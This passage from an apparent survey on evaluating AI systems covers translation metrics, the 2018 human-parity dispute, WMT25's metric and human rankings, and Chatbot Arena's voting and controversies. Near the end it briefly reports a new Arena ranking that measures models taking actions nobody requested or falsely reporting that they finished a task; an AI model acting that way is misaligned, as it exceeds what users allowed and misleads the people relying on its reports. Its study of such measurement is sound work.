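The same study cites research showing that language models tend to favour their own output. The scores that Zheng and colleagues report for translation models fit this pattern. TransRubric here averaged the scores of two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen model. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reasoned before translating, TransRubric ranked it first, 2 points ahead of the next model. A different judge, using OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, ranked it fourth, behind Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

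This evidence is only suggestive, because the two judges also had different instructions. The DeepSeek model also placed about the same under both judges when it ran without reasoning. Nobody collected human ratings that could show which ranking was right. Researchers can reduce the risk by using judges from companies whose models are not in the comparison, though models from different companies may still learn similar preferences from similar training data.

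### From past systems to new ones

A meta-evaluation describes how a metric performed on existing systems, but researchers then use the metric on new systems, which may differ in important ways. Developers may have tuned the new systems to the metric, as happened with COMET. The new systems may also make mistakes that earlier tests rarely covered, such as answering in the wrong variety of Arabic. And if the new systems are all good, the metric has to detect smaller differences than it did when it achieved a high correlation with human ratings. The reversal between BLEU and COMET shows how much a metric's standing can change in three years.

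Correlation also can't show whether a metric exaggerates progress. Multiplying all of a metric's scores by ten would make every gain look ten times as large but leave its Pearson correlation, Kendall's tau and pairwise accuracy unchanged. Even if a metric correlated perfectly with human ratings, its gains could therefore still exceed the real gains for people, as the third premise of the reality-check argument claims. To test that premise, researchers need to compare the sizes of the gains on a common scale, for example by working out how many points of human rating a typical gain in the metric corresponds to.

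A similar problem arises when a metric is used to choose the single best system. A metric that orders nearly all pairs correctly may still rank a much worse system above the best one, which loses more quality than swapping two nearly equal systems. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) uses 33 sets of WMT ratings from 2022 to 2025 to examine how well a metric's past agreement with human ratings limits the quality a developer could lose by following it. Pairwise accuracy gave a tighter limit than correlation in only 59 of 702 tests, instead of the predicted three quarters, because it counts how many systems were better than the one chosen but not how much better they were.

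The safest check is to have people rate some of the new system's outputs, but a falling share of papers on long-form text includes a human evaluation. Developers who can't collect ratings can at least follow the advice of Lavie and colleagues and avoid judging a system with any metric used to train it.

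## Headline results judged again by people

The most direct way to test the reality-check argument is to evaluate the same outputs a second time, more carefully. If the first evaluation exaggerated a gain, the gain should shrink. Researchers have done this with several prominent results in translation, summarisation and question answering, and some results looked weaker the second time while others looked stronger.

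### The 2018 claim of human parity

In March 2018 a Microsoft team announced that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for the system's translations and their scores for human translations of the same texts. The paper added that translations at parity can still contain errors, and that the result might not hold for other languages or kinds of text.

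Hassan and colleagues based the claim on human ratings rather than a metric, because they considered comparison with a reference translation nearly useless at this level of quality. They used direct assessment, asking bilingual crowd workers how accurately each translation conveyed the meaning of a Chinese sentence. The standardised scores below are in standard deviations above or below a rater's average.

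| Translation | Average score | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's best system | 69.0 | 0.237 |
| Professional translation ordered by Microsoft | 68.5 | 0.220 |
| Google translation corrected by a person | 67.3 | 0.141 |
| Best system at WMT 2017 | 62.3 | −0.094 |
| WMT's own human translation | 62.1 | −0.115 |
| Google Translate | 54.1 | −0.468 |

Each translation had at least 1,827 ratings, so a small sample doesn't by itself explain the tie. If those ratings were independent, the margin of error on the difference between the top two rows would be about 0.065, allowing only a tiny human advantage. The real margin is wider because raters scored the same sentences several times. But Hassan and colleagues repeated the evaluation on three other samples of sentences, and the system tied with the professional translation every time. If the human translations were better, something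 in the procedure must have hidden the difference.

### Whole articles instead of single sentences

The crowd workers had judged sentences in isolation and in random order. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) took translations from the same two sources and asked professional translators which was better. Four raters judged accuracy with the Chinese text in view, and four judged fluency from the English alone. Each rater judged some single sentences and some whole articles.

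| What raters judged | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

Hiring professionals was not enough to overturn the result for accuracy. They slightly preferred the machine translation when judging single sentences, but the difference was not significant. When judging whole articles, they preferred the human translation by 104 judgements to 74. Excluding ties, the share of judgements favouring the human translation rose from 46% for sentences to 58% for articles. If the judgements were independent, a change this large would occur by chance about once in 80 times.

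The Microsoft system translated each sentence separately, so it could not keep its wording consistent. In a six-sentence article about an app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the system called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees only one of the system's sentences may have no reason to object.

The evidence on accuracy comes from only four people, and more than one of them judged the same articles, so the uncertainty is larger than the significance test implies. Läubli and colleagues also assumed from the start that the professional translation was better and looked for a protocol sensitive enough to show it. That could be circular, since any protocol that favours humans would then count as a good one. This objection is much weaker for errors such as the three names for one app, which are mistakes under any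 protocol.

### Texts that began in English

About half of the 2,001 Chinese sentences in the test set were originally English news that translators had put into Chinese for WMT. Microsoft's system then translated them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, which makes it easier for a machine to translate.

In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) had two professional translators and three NLP researchers rank the human, Microsoft and Google translations. Raters saw the sentences in their original order, along with the neighbouring Chinese sentences. A statistical model called TrueSkill turned the 6,675 pairwise judgements into scores, where higher is better.

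| Sentences and raters | Human | Microsoft | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originally English, all raters | 0.77 | 1.06 | No |
| Originally Chinese, all raters | 1.94 | 1.20 | Yes |
| Originally Chinese, professional translators | 2.25 | 1.20 | Yes |
| Originally Chinese, NLP researchers | 1.32 | 0.94 | No |

The professionals also agreed with each other more often than the researchers did (kappa of 0.25 against 0.13), though both figures are low. There were only five raters, and the sentences originally written in English came from just eight articles, which may have been easier for other reasons.

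Toral and colleagues then reanalysed Microsoft's ratings. On sentences originally written in Chinese, Microsoft's crowd workers had scored the human translation about 5 points higher than the system's. On sentences originally written in English, the system was slightly ahead. The human translation's lead on the Chinese originals was borderline in a model of all the ratings (p = 0.06) and significant when they analysed those sentences alone. Including the English originals, the easier half of the test set, had hidden much of this gap. The reanalysis is the most telling part of the rebuttal because it uses the same raters and protocol.

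### Parity with which translator?

The follow-up by both groups, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation*, added a second professional translation, which an editor had revised heavily for fluency. Judging whole articles, translators preferred this version to the machine's for fluency by 61% to 18%. For accuracy they preferred it by 50% to 41%, which was not a significant difference. They preferred the first human translation to the second for accuracy by 64% to 27%. Whether the machine reached parity in accuracy therefore depended on which professional translation it was compared with.

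One of the researchers, a bilingual speaker, classified the errors in 150 sentences without knowing who or what had translated them.

| Sentences with at least one error | First human translation | Second human translation | Microsoft's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 81 | 103 | 118 |
| Wrong word | 51 | 52 | 85 |
| Missing content | 22 | 62 | 34 |
| Wrong word order | 1 | 4 | 17 |

Even the better human translation had errors in more than half of its sentences. Toral and colleagues had also found grammatical mistakes and mistranslations in the human translation Microsoft used as its benchmark. They suspected that it was either the work of an inexperienced translator or a lightly corrected machine translation. A stronger benchmark would probably have widened the gap between human and machine translation.

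A larger evaluation in another language supports the critics. In the English-to-Czech evaluation at WMT 2018, a system from Charles University scored significantly higher than the human translation. In 2019, WMT used only texts originally written in English and let raters see the surrounding document, and the human translation scored significantly higher than the same system.

The parity dispute complicates the reality-check argument because the evaluation that exaggerated progress was itself a large human evaluation, and it followed the best practice of its day.

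### Two rankings of the same systems

WMT's 2025 competition allows a cleaner comparison between metrics and people, because the organisers published a ranking from each. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) gave the metrics' ranking in August, and *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) gave the official ranking, based on human evaluation, in November. The evaluation covered 60 systems, 36 submitted by teams and 24 added by the organisers, the latter mostly general-purpose language models. The organisers report 30 language pairs, half of them judged by people, but their list has 31, of which people judged 16.

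For most pairs, the first ranking combined scores from two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, and three learned metrics, MetricX, XCOMET and CometKiwi. For each of the five, the organisers subtracted the median system's score and divided by the difference between the best score and the 25th percentile, so that a few very bad systems would not shrink the differences among the rest. They then averaged the results and rescaled them so that the best system got 1.

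Raters, mostly professional translators or linguists, then judged about 18 systems per language pair. They used ESA for 14 pairs and MQM for the other two. They saw only the half or so of the test set on which the systems' translations differed most. The two rankings therefore compare the same systems but not exactly the same texts.

### How choosing by metric inflates a score

The August report warned that its ranking might favour systems that choose among several candidate translations. One method, quality-estimation reranking, keeps the candidate that a reference-free metric scores highest. Another, minimum Bayes risk decoding, uses a metric to compare the candidates with each other and keeps the one most similar to the rest on average. Eleven teams reported using the second method in 2025.

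Suppose a system writes 20 candidates for each paragraph. Their true quality and the metric's error are unrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 5 points. The metric's scores then have a standard deviation of 7.1 points, and the highest of the 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations, or 13.2 points, above the mean. As in the earlier example of choosing among system variants, half of that lead, 6.6 points, is better quality and the other half is metric error.

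| How the chosen translations are scored | Gain over writing one candidate |
|---|---|
| True quality | 6.6 |
| A second metric whose errors correlate at 0.5 with the first's | 9.9 |
| The metric that chose them | 13.2 |

Scoring with a different metric therefore removes only part of the advantage if the two metrics make similar mistakes. The organisers hoped that averaging five scores would help, but acknowledged that learned metrics tend to agree with each other and that some teams had also optimised for LLM judges.

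Training on a metric has a similar effect, and it probably explains the biggest change between the rankings. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion parameters, came first on the metrics in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people later judged, all except English to Bhojpuri. Its developers had trained it with rewards from a larger version of XCOMET and from an LLM judge that used the same prompting method as the organisers' judges. Raters placed it in the top group in only two of those 15 pairs, English to Italian and English to Korean. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had come first on the metrics only for English to Bhojpuri, reached the top group in 14 of the 16.

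Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the training rewards may be a cause, but nobody tested a version of the model without them. The model still ranked among the top five machine systems in 13 of the 15 pairs by the raters' average scores, ahead of many much larger models.

### English to Japanese and English to Egyptian Arabic

Several systems changed places in English to Japanese. The human places below leave out the human translation, which raters put first with 89.2.

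| System | Place by metrics | Place by people | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 7 | 79.9 |
| In2x | 2 | 12 | 77.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 1 | 85.8 |
| KIKIS | 6 | Joint 13 | 76.2 |
| Algharb | 7 | 2 | 85.7 |
| Mistral Medium | 10 | 3 | 84.8 |

In2x, which used minimum Bayes risk decoding, had the highest CometKiwi score, but the two LLM judges ranked it seventh or eighth. Algharb also used a metric to choose among candidate translations, yet it rose in rank. A system that selects its output this way can still be good, so the method alone is not enough to predict a fall in rank.

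In English to Egyptian Arabic, the metrics' ranking was close to useless at the top.

| System | Place by metrics | Place by people | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | Joint 12 | 3.2 |
| Wenyiil | 2 | Joint 16 | 1.4 |
| Algharb | 3 | Joint 12 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 3 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 1 | 77.0 |
| Command A | 15 | 2 | 74.0 |
| IRB-MT | 22 | 6 | 51.9 |

Many systems had written in Modern Standard Arabic, the mistake described earlier, which raters scored zero. Of the five automatic scores, the GPT-4.1 judge's came closest to the raters' order. It gave its highest marks to Gemini, GPT-4.1, Claude and Command A. But it still gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 75 out of 100, and the other four scores outweighed its ranking.

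### One model before and after tuning

Command A appeared twice in the competition, once as an ordinary model that the organisers prompted and once as CommandA-WMT, a version adapted for translation with extra training on preferred translations and minimum Bayes risk decoding. Comparing the two shows how far a gain on the metrics carried over to human scores. The table lists the seven language pairs in which people judged both versions and the combined ranking used the learned metrics. A lower metric rank and a higher human score are better.

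| Language pair | Metric rank, before → after | Human score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 8.8 → 3.6 | 76.4 → 82.6 |
| English to Ukrainian | 7.4 → 3.9 | 84.0 → 86.3 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 4.6 → 1.3 | 86.4 → 88.7 |
| English to Italian | 8.4 → 2.6 | 73.2 → 75.5 |
| English to Korean (MQM) | 6.0 → 2.9 | −4.7 → −4.3 |
| Czech to German | 4.8 → 2.1 | 86.8 → 85.6 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 → 4.1 | 74.0 → 34.6 |

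The metrics showed an improvement in all seven pairs. Raters found an improvement in the first three, no clear difference in Italian and Korean, and a decline in German and Arabic, according to the organisers' significance tests. A gain on the metrics was therefore a reasonable but unreliable sign of a gain in human ratings. The size of the metric gain was also a poor guide to the size of the human one. The metric rank improved slightly more for Italian than for Czech, but the human score rose by 2.3 points for Italian and 6.2 for Czech.

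Command A was one of the two LLM judges in these comparisons and may have favoured text from a closely related model. The organisers list only one annotator each for English to Czech and Czech to German, so each result may reflect one person's taste.

### Other years, and parity again

WMT's metric and human rankings had also differed in 2024. The metrics ranked Unbabel's Tower-70B, which used metrics to choose its outputs, first in all 11 language pairs. Human raters placed the general-purpose model Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the top group in nine of them. Tower-70B still did well with the raters, as Shy-hunyuan-MT did a year later.

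The 2025 human evaluation is also evidence in the old dispute about whether machine translation has matched human translation. It met most of the critics' conditions, since the source texts were originally written in the source language and raters saw them in context. Human translations reached the top group in only 6 of the 15 language pairs that included them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro equalled or beat them in ten. From English to Chinese, ten systems scored higher than the human translation, which scored 82.1. The best system scored 88.4.

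This is much better evidence of parity than Microsoft had in 2018, but it still compares systems with the work of particular translators. Kocmi and colleagues note that professionals produced these translations without the extra editing that a published book or a sworn translation would get. The result also varies by language. In English to Icelandic, the human translation scored 87.5 and the best system scored 77.6.

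### When people raised the score

In the cases so far, a second evaluation mostly lowered the leading system's standing, but it can also reveal an improvement that a metric missed. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, for example, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) compared GPT-3, given only a short instruction, with models trained on large collections of news articles and reference summaries. People strongly preferred GPT-3's summaries, even though they scored lower on ROUGE. Metrics that do not need a reference summary were also unreliable.

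The trained models had learned the usual length, style and choice of facts in their collection's reference summaries. GPT-3 had not, so it could lose points for choosing different but equally important facts, as its football summary did on Liu and colleagues' fact list. A developer who relied on ROUGE alone would have concluded that prompting a general model produced worse summaries.

The human preference for GPT-3 also needs some caution, because Liu and colleagues' raters favoured its summaries even without seeing the article. But raters who did see the article liked the reference summaries least, and failing to resemble a reference is weak evidence against a summary if readers have a low opinion of the reference.

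*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, ACL 2023) found a larger error. Tests of factual question answering often use exact matching, which counts an answer as correct only if it matches one on a list word for word. If the list for "Who wrote Frankenstein?" contains only "Mary Shelley", then "The English novelist Mary Shelley wrote it" is marked wrong.

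"Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models" reports human judgments of systems' answers to questions from NQ-open, a test built from real Google searches. Automatic scoring, which checks answers against a list of accepted ones, had underrated every system. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, gained nearly 60 percentage points when it answered without examples, which brought it level with the best specialised systems. With a few examples, it set a new record. In more than half of the cases where this matching failed, the system's answer meant the same as a listed one.

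This case is stronger than the one about summaries because the correctness of an answer depends much less on a rater's taste. The problem is also easier to fix. Kamalloo and colleagues found that looser matching, which searches the answer for a pattern of words, ranked the systems much as people did, though it was still too strict.

### Which way the error goes

A metric tends to overstate gains when developers have used it, or one with similar flaws, to train a system or choose its outputs. It also overstates them when it does not measure a requirement that many systems fail, such as writing in the right variety of Arabic. It tends to understate gains when a new kind of system gives good answers in a form that differs from the references. InstructGPT's full sentences and GPT-3's summaries lost points for this reason.

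Both errors can occur in one comparison. WMT's metrics overrated Shy-hunyuan-MT relative to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they exaggerated the benefit of specialised training and understated the progress of general-purpose models.

These cases cannot show which error is more common across the field, because researchers tend to re-examine surprising results, and a check that confirmed a score would attract little attention. The evidence weakens the general form of the reality-check argument's third premise, since the metrics sometimes missed real gains. It supports a narrower version about systems that developers have optimised for the metric.

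### What a second evaluation leaves open

The second evaluation can also be wrong. An NLP researcher with translation experience rechecked part of WMT25's human evaluation for English to Serbian, marking the errors in nine translations of 40 documents. Serbian has two alphabets, and the task required Cyrillic. Some official raters had marked every word of a translation in Latin letters as an error, but they gave such translations scores ranging from 10 to 90. They had also failed to mark words that do not exist in Serbian. The researcher concluded that the official ranking had probably placed two systems too low and two others too high.

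The recheck also marked exceptionally idiomatic passages, for which ESA has no separate mark. GemTrans, from the middle of the official ranking, had the most, at 5.7% of its words, compared with about 4.2% for the human translation, but it also made many grammatical errors. Gemini stayed ahead of the human translation in both evaluations, so that result looks fairly secure. However, only one person did the recheck, and where the two evaluations disagree, a third would be needed to settle the difference.

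Collecting more ratings would not settle what raters ought to value. If the task required Egyptian Arabic, a translation into Modern Standard Arabic may score near zero even though an Egyptian reader may understand it perfectly well. The score reflects the failure to follow the task, which may differ from how useful the text is.

The first evaluation can also limit what the second can find. WMT25's organisers used the metrics to decide which systems people would judge, with eight places per language pair reserved for small open models. Raters could therefore demote a system that the metrics had overrated, but they never saw one that the metrics had underrated badly enough to exclude. For its 2026 competition, WMT (2026) planned to have people judge every submission except obviously broken ones, and to publish no preliminary ranking from metrics.

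## Public voting on chatbots

Chatbot Arena lets anyone vote, whereas most of the human evaluations described so far relied on raters recruited by researchers. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became LMArena and then Arena. Its chatbot ranking is a human evaluation that has itself become a headline number. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that the Arena's scores now influenced how people judged billions of dollars of investment.

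On the site described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a visitor types any prompt and receives answers from two models, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, voting for B, calling a tie or pressing "both are bad". The site chooses the two models and reveals their names only after the vote. The researchers also filter out conversations that mention a model or its maker, since the voter may have known which model was which. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users.

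This design avoids several weaknesses of metrics and small studies. Visitors keep bringing new prompts, so developers cannot simply train on a fixed set of test questions. Answers are not compared with a reference text, so a good answer is not marked down for taking an unexpected form, as InstructGPT's answers were under exact matching. Voters also know what they wanted from their own question, and with thousands of voters, no single person's taste matters much. Chiang and colleagues sorted the prompts into 600 topics, the largest of which made up only 1% of the prompts.

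### From votes to ratings

To allow for the strength of each model's opponents, the organisers use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each chatbot a strength and assumes that only the difference between two strengths affects who wins:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Here a and b are the strengths of A and B. A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side. The organisers then convert the strengths to the Elo scale, familiar from chess, on which

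P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If model A has a rating of 1300 and model B has 1200, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to that power is 0.56, so A should win 1/1.56, or 64%, of their contests. If a third model, C, has a rating of 1100, A should beat it 76% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two.

| Difference in rating | Expected win rate | Direct votes needed for 80% power |
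|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 50.3% | 240,000 |
| 10 points | 51.4% | 9,500 |
| 30 points | 54.3% | 1,050 |
| 100 points | 64.0% | 100 |

The last column comes from the earlier formula for statistical power, assuming independent votes and no ties. Each model's results against shared opponents also help to rank the two, but confirming a lead of a few points still takes a very large number of votes.

The ratings are relative. Adding 50 points to every model's rating would not change the predictions, so the organisers fixed one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114. A rising top score is therefore evidence that new models beat old ones more often, which is progress, but it doesn't show whether the answers were good enough to use. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that people's standards have risen. If voters become equally strict with both answers, the ratings need not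 change, but more people may press "both are bad" even if the models are no worse.

A single rating also averages over different abilities. In a small test with an LLM judge and 30 prompts per topic, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat Llama 2 on 97% of prompts about programming games in Python but only 53% of requests for film recommendations. The gap between two models in the ranking therefore depends on what visitors ask.

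### How little separates the top models

*The World's Best AI Models Have a New King* (Elmarhar, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the ranking. It still led in early September, with 1507 points to 1505 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1504 for Claude Fable 5.1, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese news site IT之家. The leader's margin of error was 5 points after 27,189 votes, so the three would count as tied under the summary's own rule. The top ten were within about 15 points of each other, a gap that gives the stronger model an expected win rate of 52%. Kimi K3, in 12th place with 1489 points, would be expected to win about 47% of its contests with the leader.

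Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, measured this fragility another way, by finding and removing the votes that did most to keep the leading model ahead, then recalculating the ratings. In a set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two was enough to change the leader from one version of GPT-4 to another. In those two votes, the second-place version had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

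This was a worst case, because Huang and colleagues chose which votes to remove. Losing two votes at random would rarely matter unless the leaders were almost exactly tied. The same problem occurs outside chatbot rankings and amateur voting. In a dataset of nearly 110,000 professional basketball games, removing 17 games changed the top team. The chatbot result is good evidence against giving first place much weight, but it doesn't show that the ranking fails to separate strong models from weak ones.

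MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully written questions and expert raters, was much more stable. Changing its top-ranked model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues credit the experts and the questions, but MT-bench also compared only six models, and a larger gap between the top two would also have made the ranking more stable.

### Length and formatting

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) examined whether voters were rewarding the look of an answer. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, added four features to the Bradley–Terry model: length, headings, bold text and lists. The probability that A wins becomes

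P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

Each z is the difference between the two answers' values for one feature, divided by the sum of those values and then normalised. The difference between 20 and 40 words therefore counts for much more than the difference between 500 and 520. Each γ measures how strongly voters favour that feature. The terms a and b should then reflect strength apart from these features.

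Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, while the other three were between 0.019 and 0.031. If LMSYS normalised by the standard deviation, as is usual, then when two models were equally strong, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other would win about 56% of the time. That advantage equals about 43 rating points, nearly three times the gap between first and tenth place in September 2026.

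| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Three models that had tied for sixth place ended up fourth, 11th and 18th. Formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus further than length alone did, even though the coefficients for formatting were small. Longer answers tend to have more lists and headings, which makes it hard to separate the effects of length and formatting. The coefficient for lists was 0.111 when LMSYS left out length and 0.031 when it included length.

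The adjustment can also overcorrect. LMSYS acknowledges that a step-by-step explanation may make an answer both longer and better, in which case the adjustment removes credit the model earned. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials, which could separate the two effects by showing some voters an answer with its formatting and others the same answer without it.

Developers can also appeal to voters in ways that the four features don't capture. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues noted that newer models on the site seemed more emotionally expressive, and extended the adjustment to emoji and sentiment. Crowd workers in the study by Hosking and colleagues missed more factual errors when the wording was confident, and confident wording would be harder to count than headings.

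### The Llama 4 dispute

In early April 2025, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that this confused users, because the model seemed worse than others ranked below it. The article repeats TechCrunch's likely explanation that Meta had entered a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality". The votes may have fairly reflected visitors' preferences, but people who downloaded Llama 4 because of its rank got a different version from the one visitors had voted for.

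The organisers replied that they had helped Meta test Llama 4 before its release, as they had done for many other companies. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined several sources covering two million contests and 243 models to investigate how much of this testing took place. They found 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Companies could test many versions at once and publish the score of only the one they released.

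### What private testing adds to a score

Publishing the highest of several scores exaggerates a model's strength even if all the versions are identical, because the winner has probably been lucky. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena's organisers object in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. They are right, but a company that can hide the lower score benefits from that noise. With margins of about 21 points either way, the best of 27 identical copies of a model would on average score roughly 20 points too high.

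More votes reduce this effect. LMArena calculates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which then fades as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues report much larger gains from a simulation, but their figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena points out that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary, so neither figure measures what happened on the site.

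According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Singh and colleagues replied to LMArena that versions of a model often do differ in ability. When they entered two versions of a larger Aya model, the versions scored 1097 and 1059. LMArena sees choosing the better version as a benefit, because it thinks a good test should help developers find their best model.

This defence works only if voters reward what makes a model better. As with an automatic metric, a version that won by luck would lose its advantage as new votes came in, but one that won by writing longer and friendlier answers would keep it. LMArena promised that if a company tested more than ten versions at once, the site would label the scores "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. That would not correct for selection based on style. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score and limit each company to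 perhaps three private versions at a time, which would at least have shown readers how many versions a company had chosen from.

### Unequal access to votes and prompts

Companies that enter models can also learn what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. LMArena objected that open models accounted for 40.9%, not the 8.8% it attributed to the study. Much of this dispute is about definitions, because Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%. The two groups together make 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

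The organisers say they show the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. That is a reasonable aim for a free chatbot service, but the practice also gives companies that are already ahead more information about the voters.

Past prompts are useful because visitors submit some of them again. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts in their December 2024 sample reappeared word for word in January. To test how much such data helps, they trained three copies of a small language model that differed only in the share of training examples from Chatbot Arena. They then compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using GPT-4o as the judge.

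| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

LMArena replied that no people voted in this test, so it doesn't prove that the training would raise a model's rating on the site. ArenaHard's rankings have had a 98.6% correlation with the site's, but that figure is based on past models and may not hold for one trained specifically on Arena data.

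Singh and colleagues take the flat scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, as a sign that the gains do not carry over to other tasks. But MMLU is a poor test of this, because a model can become much better at conversation without learning new facts. A more convincing test would have people outside the site use the three models for their own work.

The researchers acknowledge that they were not neutral, since several worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site. The organisers were also defending their own platform. The counts of private models and the training results are still specific enough for others to check.

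### Ratings that go out of date

The changing mix of prompts also makes it harder to compare old and new models. Singh and colleagues found that prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Meanwhile, the site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models they studied, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. A multilingual model dropped early would keep a rating based mostly on English prompts.

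In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the ranking of the other three. The researchers chose the win rates themselves, and had one model beat another 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second, so the simulation shows that retiring a model can change the ranking but doesn't measure how often this happens in practice. Still, it is a reason to distrust small differences between models from different years.

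### Arena in late 2026

The site still uses blind voting and is free for individuals. It also has separate rankings for tasks such as web development and video. The former research project is now a company that sells evaluations to the developers it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this service, which gives customers detailed analyses based on users' feedback, began in September 2025 and had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. Visitors had by then submitted more than 10 million comparisons. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion that October, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

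Companies that buy these analyses learn in more detail what voters like, which could help them improve their models or merely appeal to the voters. This doesn't mean that they can buy a higher rank.

Arena has also begun to measure behavior that a preference vote can miss. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) describes a new alignment ranking, which measures whether models take actions nobody requested, attribute facts to the wrong source, or falsely report finishing a task. A visitor who believes a false report might well vote for the model that made it.

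Other researchers have used blind voting with narrower groups of users. *DSArena* (2026) describes Copilot Arena, where programmers compare code suggestions in their own editors, and SciArena, where voters compare long answers to scientific questions. On DSArena itself, people compare complete data analyses, and the platform records their reasons along with objective features of each analysis and report. Voters on these platforms are more likely to have a real use for the answer, but they are fewer than the visitors to a general chatbot.

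### Who votes, and what they notice

Chiang and colleagues expected most of their voters to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models, and the voters' interests affect which questions are asked. Singh and colleagues note that in a sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded many tasks involving long documents. A high rating therefore reflects the preferences of the site's visitors on the questions they asked, and may not predict how a hospital or a law firm would rate the same model.

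Voters can also miss mistakes. To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge 160 contests for each of two pairs of models. The students didn't know which model had written which answer. They spent three to five minutes on each contest and looked up facts where necessary.

| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Its win rate among voters | Its win rate among the students | Agreement between voters and students | Agreement between the two students |
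|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 81% | 87% and 89% | 73% and 78% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 83% and 89% | 74% and 83% | 79% |

Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality. But GPT-4 Turbo was much stronger than its opponent in both pairs, so the agreement expected by chance was high, at 67% to 75% if ties had little effect on these figures. The votes on individual answers were therefore much noisier than they appear from the raw agreement, although they still identified the better model.

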